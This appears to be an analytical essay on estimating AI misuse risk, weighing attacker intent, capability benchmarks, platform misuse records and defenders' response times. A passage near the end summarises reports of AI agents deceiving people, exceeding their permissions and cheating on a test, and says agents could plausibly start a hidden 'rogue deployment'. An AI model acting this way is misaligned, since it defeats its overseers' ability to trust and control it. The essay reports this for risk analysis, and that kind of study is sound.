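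Analysts who leave out intent write that a model "could enable" a catastrophe, and readers supply their own attempt rate. One reader may imagine an attack every year and another may imagine one every thousand years, so they can agree with the sentence but disagree widely about the risk. If the analyst explicitly guessed a rate, such as one attempt per million person-years, readers could at least see where they disagree.

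### Planning for what an adversary could do

A better version of the opposing view is that people should plan for capability because intentions can change faster than anyone can build defences. This version is a rule for making decisions, and it drops the claim that harm can be estimated without considering intent.

Suppose a peaceful neighbour has a 5% chance each year of turning hostile. If it takes five years to build a defence, the chance that the neighbour turns hostile before the defence is ready is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the defence takes a month, the chance is about 0.4%. With the five-year delay, a government could be right that its neighbour is peaceful today and still regret relying on that.

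How well this argument applies to AI depends on the safeguard. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters within days of noticing new misuse, so it can wait for evidence about attackers. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and vaccine stockpiles and laws on screening orders for synthetic DNA take years to put in place. Planning for capability is much easier to defend in these cases.

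However, the rule still depends on a judgement about how quickly intent might change. If the neighbour's chance of turning hostile were 0.1% a year, a five-year delay would carry a risk of only 0.5%. Analysts can study such changes. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, which shows that motives can spread quickly. But the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

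The rule also gives no way to choose between threats when there isn't enough money to defend against all of them. The military intelligence officers who developed the doctrine took this into account. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* describes how, under army doctrine, an officer's estimate ended with a list of the enemy's capabilities and, where there was enough information, the relative probability that the enemy would use each one. Smith recounts in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* that the CIA borrowed heavily from the armed forces' methods when it was new because it had no comparable doctrine of its own. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, describes Soviet intentions as "the fundamental element of threat assessment" and capabilities as the second element.

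### Applying the same test to capability

Anyone with access to a model can check whether it solves 80% of the tasks on a benchmark. Risk depends on whether a model with this score would help people do serious harm, which is often as hard to test as a claim about intent. If a year passes without a reported attack, an analyst who believes the model would help can say that criminals haven't discovered it yet, that the safeguards worked or that attacks went unreported. Any of these may be true. But if the analyst would accept one of them after every quiet year, the claim that the model would help is as unfalsifiable as the claim that attackers are waiting.

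Safety frameworks often set vague thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift", without giving a number. A developer and its critics can then look at the same trial and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Researchers can test parts of the inference from benchmark score to harm separately. The two biology studies that CSIS reported did this, and the results for written protocols differed from those for laboratory work. That is evidence against treating a good protocol as a sign of practical success, at least for the models in those studies. No comparable experiment can show whether more people would attack if the laboratory work became easier, so the last part of the inference still depends on a judgment about intent.

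### Barriers that explain away every high score

Critics of intent-based estimates have good reason to worry that a developer could cite a new barrier each time a model passes a test. When a model does well on written biology questions, the developer can reply that attackers would still need hands-on skill, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. If a later model can teach that skill, the developer can say that attackers would still struggle to get materials. If a model helps with that too, the developer can say that almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic. Each of these barriers may be real, but if the developer can always cite another, no test result can change its conclusion that the model is safe to release.

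One way to detect this is to check whether the estimate changes when a barrier is removed. Suppose an analyst believes that three independent barriers each stop 90% of attackers, so that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a trial then shows that AI has removed one barrier, the estimate should rise to one in 100. An analyst who still says one in 1,000 must think the remaining barriers are stronger than before or that there is another one. There may be good evidence for either belief, but the analyst needs a reason other than wanting to keep the old estimate.

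Estimates based on intent are harder to abuse if the analyst says in advance what would show that a barrier has fallen. Righetti does this for two barriers. The laboratory barrier falls if a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. The planning barrier falls if graduates with AI help can, within two weeks, design an attack plan that expert judges rate at least 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. If AI systems passed both tests and there were no new safeguards, Righetti would have to raise the estimate of yearly risk from 0.15% to about 1%.

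People who warn of danger should also have to name the observation that would change their estimate. Otherwise, an analyst can explain away every year without an attack by imagining a patient attacker, just as a developer can explain away every high benchmark score by imagining a barrier that would stop attackers. An estimate can still account for an untested barrier, which may be real, by using a range wide enough to include the possibility that it stops almost nobody.

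## What can be observed about attackers and defenders

Analysts can narrow a wide range for an attempt rate or an untested barrier by finding out what attackers do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), by Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco, argues that little research on AI and hacking had done this, and that many papers treated a model's success on hacking tasks as direct evidence of risk. In its view, a benchmark only helps to show how reliably a model could do a malicious task. Whether attackers adopt the model also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims at once, requires little expertise and helps them evade defences.

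Their main example was phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. The FBI saw no notable increase in reports between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, after which the numbers stayed roughly stable. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free domain names. If losing free domain names cut phishing sharply and the release of ChatGPT caused no visible rise, the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't what had limited phishing.

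Benchmarks may have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. They also point to a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool an image-recognition system. More than 7,700 papers cite one early study, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case in which criminals used the method in these papers to do harm in a working system.

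Later figures mostly support them on phishing. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches with data up to November 2025, phishing accounted for 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's own investigations, reports that email phishing fell from 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Attackers telephoned victims more often instead, and voice phishing reached 11%.

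Neither the share nor the number of attacks can show how much attackers use AI. If phishing stays at 16% of breaches while the number of breaches doubles, phishing breaches double too. A gang could also replace its human writers with a model and send the same number of emails. theCUBE Research reports that phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques Verizon observed for getting into a network. So attackers had adopted AI for phishing, apparently without making phishing a more common cause of breaches.

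Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own risk assessment has held up less well. They tested models on technical questions that a hacker might ask a chatbot, and judged that this kind of help posed only a moderate risk. Attackers have since moved from asking questions to having AI agents do the work.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a way to sort the evidence about whether people will misuse an AI system. They ask three questions about any pairing of a system and a malicious use:

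1. **Plausibility:** Could the system do this at all? Testers play the part of an attacker and try to make it succeed once.
2. **Performance:** How well, how reliably and how cheaply does it do this, compared with other tools? Researchers use benchmarks, experiments and cost models.
3. **Observed use:** Do people use it this way in practice? The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, outside investigations and incident databases.

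Benchmarks and uplift studies belong to the second stage, where AI-written phishing did well. Lukošiūtė and Swanda complained that researchers seldom went on to the third stage, in which investigators try to find out who uses the system, exactly what they use it for and how often.

Observing attackers and defenders can change what the earlier tests should look for. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide from the police. More testing of whether the code could help Soviet spies wouldn't have revealed that threat.

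### Intent in a risk score

AI companies can observe misuse directly when customers' requests pass through their computers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each user's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The most common use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was to develop malware and other tools before an attack, which 69% of the accounts did. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

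Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with three components:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they seem, what threat intelligence suggests about them, and how they try to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user works through a tool that can automate actions.
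- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences.

Unlike most capability thresholds, this score includes intent, but only as one of four factors that share the Threat points. The score also adds its components rather than multiplying them. Suppose a curious beginner accidentally builds a program that could spread between computers and do great damage. The beginner's account might get 5 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, for a total of 55. If the components were multiplied, a zero for intent would make the total zero.

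Using this sum as a forecast would repeat the mistake of giving a high score to an attack that nobody wants to carry out. Guru and colleagues chose addition to identify which accounts deserve attention, and they say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The beginner's program is worth investigating because somebody else could use it.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. A simple formula shows how much better it would have to be to explain all of it:

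observed odds = true odds × (share of higher-risk actors in the sample ÷ share of low-risk actors in the sample)

The observed ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose roughly 2.5-fold, from about 0.50 (33.5 ÷ 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 ÷ 43.9). The true mix of attackers could have stayed the same if Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a higher-risk actor, relative to a low-risk one, had also risen 2.5-fold. That would be a large improvement in one year, so some of the rise is probably real, but the study can't show how much.

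Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their sample can't establish this, because it includes only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. The sample could grow because investigators wrote fuller notes, even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

Users' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). This suggests that safety frameworks, which mostly describe attackers by their skill, leave out much of what makes a user dangerous. The correlation may be stronger among attackers in general, because the sample is missing unskilled people who achieved nothing worth documenting, and their absence tends to weaken it.

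### How attackers used AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, propaganda and weapons development. All but one of the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was a company copying a model's abilities, and Anthropic otherwise found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

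The absence of Fable and Mythos from the cases is poor evidence that attackers have no use for them. Serious attackers may not need the most capable model, in which case small improvements at the top of a benchmark may not change the risk much. But attackers may also have wanted the best models and been unable to get past the stronger safeguards on them. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed.

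In the hacking cases, attackers used AI for far more than finding and exploiting software flaws. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used it to research targets, set up websites, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt any that had been detected. A hacking benchmark would cover some of this work, but it wouldn't measure how much time an attacker saves by using a model to organise stolen files.

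These cases contain examples of all four of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's reasons for adopting AI:

- **Cost:** A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on other people's stolen access keys.
- **Scale:** A member of a criminal network had software search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.
- **Expertise:** Two undergraduates belonged to a Chinese-speaking team that targeted roughly fifty organisations.
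- **Evasion:** The espionage group automated the rebuilding of its malware.

Scale also mattered more than advanced ability in a fraud case. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps, where about 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The company still hired real people for live video calls to convince users that the apps were genuine. A persuasion test wouldn't have shown that the company couldn't automate those calls.

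Cases like these provide good evidence about attackers' targets and their motives, which include money, politics and espionage. They also show that attackers with different motives have adopted similar methods. The evidence for Anthropic's estimates of uplift is weaker. The company looks at how much AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth, and says that some of these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody observed the same attackers working without AI.

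Verizon's data suggest that AI mostly helped attackers do things that other people could already do. The typical AI-assisted malware technique already appeared in 55 known examples of malware. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. The uplift could still have been large, because someone who couldn't have written the malware before may now be able to attack. Verizon's AI findings don't independently confirm Anthropic's, since Guru and colleagues contributed some of their results to the Verizon report.

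### Five biological cases with unclear intent

Anthropic's tests can no longer rule out that its models could help with biological weapons. The company acknowledges that such tests also can't show whether anyone would use a model for this. To provide a different kind of evidence, it published five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support either medicine or weapons.

The first began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilians would do the research at a military institute. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where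 Anthropic doesn't offer it.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models restricted this work to two weaker models, which Anthropic judged had provided mainly clerical help. The third user had Opus 5, a much more capable model, draft a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. This took about an hour, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two cases concerned toxins and venoms with possible medical uses. In one, the researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

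Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence and a co-author of the study of banned accounts, told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). But Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, called the scientists "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". He and Klein were discussing the same cases, so better records of what people do with a model don't necessarily show what they intend.

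#### What the signals can show

Nathan Paxton argues in an NTI article that using a dual-use tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. He notes that Anthropic tried to get around this problem by combining technical signals, such as the type of virus, with social ones, such as the researcher's institution and any attempts to hide their identity or location.

As with a military build-up, such signals are weak evidence if people with innocent aims often show them too. Suppose one in 1,000 scientists doing this kind of work belongs to a weapons programme. In a country where Anthropic blocks access, 95% of weapons scientists might hide their location, but so might 90% of the others, since nobody there can use Claude openly. Learning that a user hides their location would barely change the one-in-1,000 chance that they belong to a weapons programme. If links to a military institute are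 ten times as common among weapons scientists as among the others, finding such a link would raise the chance to about 1%.

Secret state programmes are especially hard to identify in this way. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An honest answer from one of them would therefore have been misleading. If a state's intent follows from its larger goals, as Paxton argues, identifying that intent may require evidence that no AI company has.

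Anthropic banned the accounts anyway. It could do so without proving intent because the users had evaded its regional restrictions. Uncertainty about intent can also justify refusing help when the possible harm is large enough. If p is the chance that the work is for a weapon, refusing is worthwhile when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of refusing legitimate work

At p = 1%, refusing is justified only if the harm it prevents is more than 99 times the harm of turning away a legitimate scientist. Refusing may prevent less harm than it seems to, because a refused user can go elsewhere. The platform in the first case used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator regained access to Claude within days of the bans.

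Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. This search is more useful than the five published cases for judging how common such work is, because Anthropic chose those cases as illustrations.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues that there is no longer any doubt that some people will try to misuse AI. That is clearly right for hacking and fraud. The five biological cases are good evidence that scientists evade restrictions to get help with dual-use research, but none is a confirmed attempt to build a weapon. Counting them as five such attempts would assume an intent that Anthropic couldn't establish.

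### How quickly defenders respond

Defenders' responses are easier to measure than attackers' intent, because companies know when they fixed a flaw or found an intruder. The table shows the latest figures from Verizon and Mandiant.

| Measure | Source | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a critical flaw fully | Verizon | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of critical flaws fully fixed | Verizon | 38% | 26% |
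| Average time from a fix's release to exploitation | Mandiant | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Median time before anyone detects an intruder | Mandiant | 11 days | 14 days |
| Time for one gang to hand a network to another | Mandiant | over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) |

Exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into a network, accounting for 31% of breaches. The flaws Verizon classes as critical are those on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

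All five measures have worsened for defenders, but they don't necessarily show that defenders are working less well. The typical organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws then would now fix 26% of 150, or 39 flaws. Combining the figures this way is rough, but it suggests defenders fixed about as many flaws as before and fell behind because there were more to fix.

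The average time to exploitation can also mislead, because a few extreme cases can pull it down. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average has turned negative. Mandiant puts it at minus seven days, which means that attackers start using a flaw, on average, a week before a fix exists. But the average would also be minus seven days if attackers exploited nine flaws five days after a fix and a tenth 115 days before one. Installing each fix within four days of its release would still protect a company against nine of those ten.

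The longer detection time partly reflects who the attackers are. Mandiant attributes it to espionage groups and dishonest insiders, who try to stay hidden for months, whereas ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand money. If espionage groups make up a larger share of cases, the median can rise even if defenders detect each type of attacker as quickly as before. The median is still far below the 146 days of 2015.

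Ransomware payments also give some evidence of how much harm each successful attack does. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and that the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. These figures leave out the cost of lost business and repairs, which victims bear whether or not they pay.

#### The effect of AI on defence

None of these figures separates the effect of AI from other causes. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers think attackers are exploiting more flaws mainly because companies can't keep up with fixes, and less because of AI. The researchers expect newer models to make the problem worse. Verizon says its data predate the latest advances in frontier models, and Mandiant's investigations end in December 2025. An analyst who used these figures to assess an attack in late 2026 would have to guess how much AI had changed them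 by then.

Anthropic's espionage case suggests one way defence might get harder. Security companies normally learn to recognise attackers' malware, which forces the attackers to write more. If AI agents can rebuild the malware automatically, replacing it takes attackers much less work. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could now adapt faster than defenders, "at least in theory", but one group's success doesn't show how often this happens.

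Defenders can use AI too. Before releasing its most capable model widely, Anthropic studied the model's hacking abilities through Project Glasswing, a programme in which Verizon takes part, so that defenders could prepare before attackers had similar tools. If this works, later figures should show faster fixes or fewer successful attacks.

For estimates of cybercrime, using these measurements is already better than assuming that defences stay the same. They are less useful for engineered epidemics, because successful attacks are too rare for us to judge how well defences such as screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks work.

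### What platform records leave out

A company's records cover only the misuse it detects. Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, and that collecting more data can make this bias worse if the added cases are also easy to detect. In biology, for example, Anthropic expects that someone who openly asks for help with a weapon is probably unsophisticated, while a skilled weapons developer would present the work as ordinary science, so the clearest cases of harmful intent may come from the people least able to act on it.

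Each company also sees only its own platform. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no record with the developer. Some users Anthropic caught also used other companies' models, and one researcher developing military software ran a private model alongside Claude. When a user disappears from Anthropic's records, they may have given up or switched models.

Even the number of attackers on one platform is uncertain, because people can share an account or have several. In the smallpox-related case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one account. In another case, one team of Russian drone developers had nine accounts, eight of which it used only for ordinary freelance work. Calculating an attempt rate also requires knowing how many capable people don't attack, and most of them never do anything that a threat intelligence team would record.

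Companies could estimate how many attackers they miss by comparing their lists, using a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (found by company A × found by company B) ÷ found by both

If one company finds 100 attackers, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400. The companies would have found 160 different attackers and missed 240. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change an attacker's chance of being on the other. Anthropic tells other AI companies about the attackers it finds, which increases the overlap and would make the estimate too low. Attackers who use only one company's models would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

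Published cases need even more caution than full records. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. AI carried out the attack from start to finish in many of them, but they can't show that it now does so in most attacks. Anthropic also draws policy conclusions from these cases, such as limiting advanced biological help to trusted users, but outsiders can't inspect the cases it left out. When Goldstein and Sastry wrote in 2024, no third party verified whether AI companies catch the misuse they look for.

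The records are also limited to past models. Goldstein and Sastry note that people who ignored one generation of AI systems may adopt the next.

Risk estimates could therefore overweight platform records too, because they are as easy to track as benchmark scores. A company can count the accounts it bans every month. If the number falls after the company adds a new filter, some attackers may have stopped, but others may have learned to hide or moved to a model they can download. The count would not include a gang that works only on a downloaded model, however many attacks it carried out.

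## Procedures for limiting the bias

Researchers have proposed several procedures that could stop analysts from relying too heavily on the evidence that is easiest to collect. They have tested some of these in other fields but hardly any on AI risk, so the case for most of them rests on reasoning about how they would work.

### Estimating attempts and defences first

The simplest way to prevent anchoring is to have analysts write down their estimates of attempts, defences and harm before they see the model's test results. They can revise these estimates afterwards, but they have to give a written reason for each change, such as "easier attacks will draw in new gangs", so that colleagues can challenge the reasoning.

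Fingerprint examiners work in a similar way. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official review found that after seeing Mayfield's prints, the examiners began to find features in the blurred print that weren't there. FBI examiners now record the features of a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

Nobody appears to have tried varying the order of information when eliciting AI risk estimates, but a small pilot study suggests that the order matters. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal gang was to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then considered five hacking tasks from easiest to hardest,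 each time assuming that the task was the hardest the model could solve. Some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with every task. Part of the rise was justified, because a more capable model should help at least as much as a less capable one. Giving different experts the tasks in different orders would show how much of the rise came from the order.

Estimating the other factors first requires only an extra round of work, but it fails when analysts already know roughly how well the model scores, as most people who follow AI will. Specialists in fraud or policing may therefore be better placed to make the first estimates. The first estimates can also become anchors, so that analysts revise them too little when a new capability would attract more attackers.

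### A row and a range for every factor

If an assessment includes a table with a row for each factor, an analyst who hasn't studied the attempt rate must either enter a guess or leave a visible gap. A range next to the guess shows how uncertain it is.

For SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. The ranges varied in quality. An expert who disagrees with most of the group should usually be less certain and so give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group's average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts. One expert also gave an estimate that was one-third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that figure.

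To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI. AI can multiply such a probability by at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, so they lost little information about uplift. But the shortcut would hide an improvement in defences. If better security software cut an attacker's chance of success at one step from 85% to 40%, the total risk would fall by more than half, but the estimate would miss this because the experts weren't asked about that step.

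A longer table isn't always better. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, and that analysts usually treat the factors in each pair as independent. They often aren't, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. A short table with ranges wide enough to reflect the uncertainty may be more reliable than a long one with many unexamined relationships, though neither accounts for routes to harm that nobody thought to include.

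### Routine sensitivity analysis

Once every factor has a range, an analyst can move one factor from the bottom of its range to the top, hold the others fixed, and record how much the result changes. This takes minutes in a spreadsheet. Jackson and colleagues note that if large changes in a factor barely affect the result, errors in that factor matter less. A factor that changes the result a lot is a good candidate for more research, even if no benchmark measures it.

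The check depends on realistic ranges. If the attempt rate is uncertain by a factor of 100 but an overconfident analyst gives it a twofold range, it will seem to matter less than a capability factor with a fourfold range. Changing one factor at a time also misses interactions between factors. For instance, Righetti's estimate of deaths from engineered epidemics rose far more when laboratory success and attempts increased together than when either increased alone.

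Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing several risk models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which of two safeguards would prevent more of it, and that may be all a developer needs to know. The shared answer is less reassuring if both teams used the same benchmark and experts.

### Bayesian networks that include defences

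*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also led by Krystal Jackson, proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate AI risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a table that lists the probability of each possible state, given the states of the nodes with arrows pointing to it. In the white paper's phishing example, the nodes include an AI system's command of language and the quality of a company's email filtering, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

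A much smaller network with invented numbers shows how an update works. One node is whether the email is convincing, and the other is whether the company's filter is up to date. Each has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other.

| Email | Filter | Chance that an employee opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Up to date | 5% |
| Convincing | Outdated | 40% |
| Unconvincing | Up to date | 1% |
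| Unconvincing | Outdated | 10% |

The four combinations are equally likely, so the overall chance is the average of the last column, 14%. Suppose a test shows that attackers using a new model always write convincing emails. Only the first two rows still apply, and the chance rises to (5% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 22.5%. If the analyst then learns that the company has an up-to-date filter, the chance falls to 5%. In this example, the information about defence changes the estimate more than the information about capability.

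The network also works backwards. Suppose the analyst knows nothing about the email or the filter, but learns that an employee opened a malicious email. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the filter was outdated is:

0.25 × (0.40 + 0.10) ÷ 0.14 ≈ 89%

The same calculation gives an 80% chance that the email was convincing. An incident can therefore be evidence about defences as well as attackers.

The choice of arrows also affects the answer. This network has no arrow between the two nodes, which amounts to assuming that companies don't react to better phishing. If convincing emails led 80% of companies to update their filters, the chance for a convincing email would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, instead of 22.5%.

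Larger networks are hard to build, because a node with ten two-state nodes pointing to it needs a table with 1,024 rows. Standard networks also don't allow arrows to form a loop, so an analyst has to model a contest between attackers and defenders as a series of time steps. Jackson and her co-authors tried some small networks and found plenty of published information, but extracting and combining it took a lot of work. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn a test result into a probability, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase demand. They suggest checking whether a network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later attacks.

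### Means, motive and opportunity

METR has applied a similar separation of factors to harm that AI agents might cause themselves. Its first Frontier Risk Report examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its three questions, which are much like a detective's questions about means, motive and opportunity:

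- What were the agents capable of?
- Would they attempt harmful actions?
- Could those attempts succeed, given the safeguards?

Benchmarks played a large part only in the first answer. METR used six benchmarks, along with eight open-ended tasks and information about how the companies used their agents. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth.

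To assess motive, METR looked at incidents, including some that companies reported privately and some from its own tests, and gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish or appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed that July, fits this pattern because it helped the models cheat on a test.

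On the third question, METR found that companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. A capability score alone could not have supported this second conclusion, which depends partly on how the company responds. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

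The main drawback is that METR needed access to internal models and information that companies don't publish. Developers have no comparable way to study the motives of people who might misuse a model. METR also states its conclusions in words rather than probabilities, so one reader may take "plausibly" to mean 5% and another 50%.

### Rating the knowledge behind each number

An estimate of 5% can come from a thousand recorded attacks or from one person's hunch. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven has long argued that a description of risk should make this difference clear. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), a study of autonomous ships, uses a definition in this tradition:

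risk description = (H, S, Q, K)

H is the set of hazardous events, S is the set of severity levels, Q gives the probabilities, and K is the background knowledge used to assign them. The study calculates Q with a Bayesian network but notes that the network doesn't express uncertainty about K, which includes the judgements used to fill in the network's tables. An analyst therefore needs to describe the quality of that knowledge separately.

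In 2009, Flage and Aven proposed criteria for rating the strength of the knowledge behind a risk assessment. They rate knowledge as strong if experts understand the phenomenon well, the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, and experts broadly agree. They rate it as weak if one of these conditions clearly fails, and moderate in between.

The criteria help separate an AI model's score from what people infer from it. Even if an evaluator has strong knowledge that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the claim that the model would double criminals' success rate could be weakly supported, because the experts in the SaferAI pilot disagreed about how well such tasks represent real attacks.

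The rating takes little effort, but readers who ignore every row marked "weak" bring back the streetlight effect. A weak rating should widen the factor's range without changing its role in the calculation. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that the rating mainly helps people outside the assessment team decide what to do next, such as collecting more data, and isn't a grade for the assessment.

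The ratings are judgements. A structured group discussion of assumptions can make them less arbitrary, but the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL warns that the results may depend on who takes part and how the facilitator runs the discussion. Experts' confidence is also a poor substitute for data. Attempts at rare attacks provide little relevant data or feedback on outcomes, and Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that invalid probability judgements are common where experts lack these.

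### Stating in advance what would change the estimate

An unwelcome result is harder to explain away if analysts decide beforehand how they would respond to it. Righetti did this for two barriers to biological attacks. An analyst can do the same for attempted attacks, for example by promising to double the estimated rate of attempts if recorded attempts double and detection hasn't improved.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted analysts to list their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to update a risk model when that evidence changes. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, a new capability evaluation and the failure of a core assumption. Two of these four are about capability, so a balanced set would also include changes in defences, such as companies fixing software flaws much faster or slower.

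Medical regulation offers a precedent. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes US guidance under which companies set out in advance how they will change an AI medical device and check each change. The article also recommends expiry dates for evaluation frameworks. A benchmark would then lose its official role unless someone showed that it still measured what it was supposed to.

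A developer could make its triggers useless by choosing ones so extreme that nothing would ever meet them. Outside reviewers can object when the developer publishes its triggers, which is easier than arguing about its motives after a bad result. Some events will fit none of the triggers, so analysts still need to be able to revise an estimate for other reasons.

### Trials of debiasing methods

The best-supported exercise for an individual is to consider the opposite. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning either a high or a low price. When the experts first had to say what counted against that price, the difference between the two groups' valuations shrank by more than half. A risk analyst could spend a few minutes listing reasons a benchmark score might be a poor guide to real attacks. The list should include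 reasons the score might be too low as well as too high, or the exercise will push every estimate down.

Warnings have a weaker record. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2005) found that warning people about anchoring, or paying them for accuracy, helped when they had come up with the starting number themselves but not when the experimenter had supplied it. An analyst reading a benchmark score is closer to the second situation. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds more support for payment, but paying for accuracy is impractical when nobody will know the right answer for decades.

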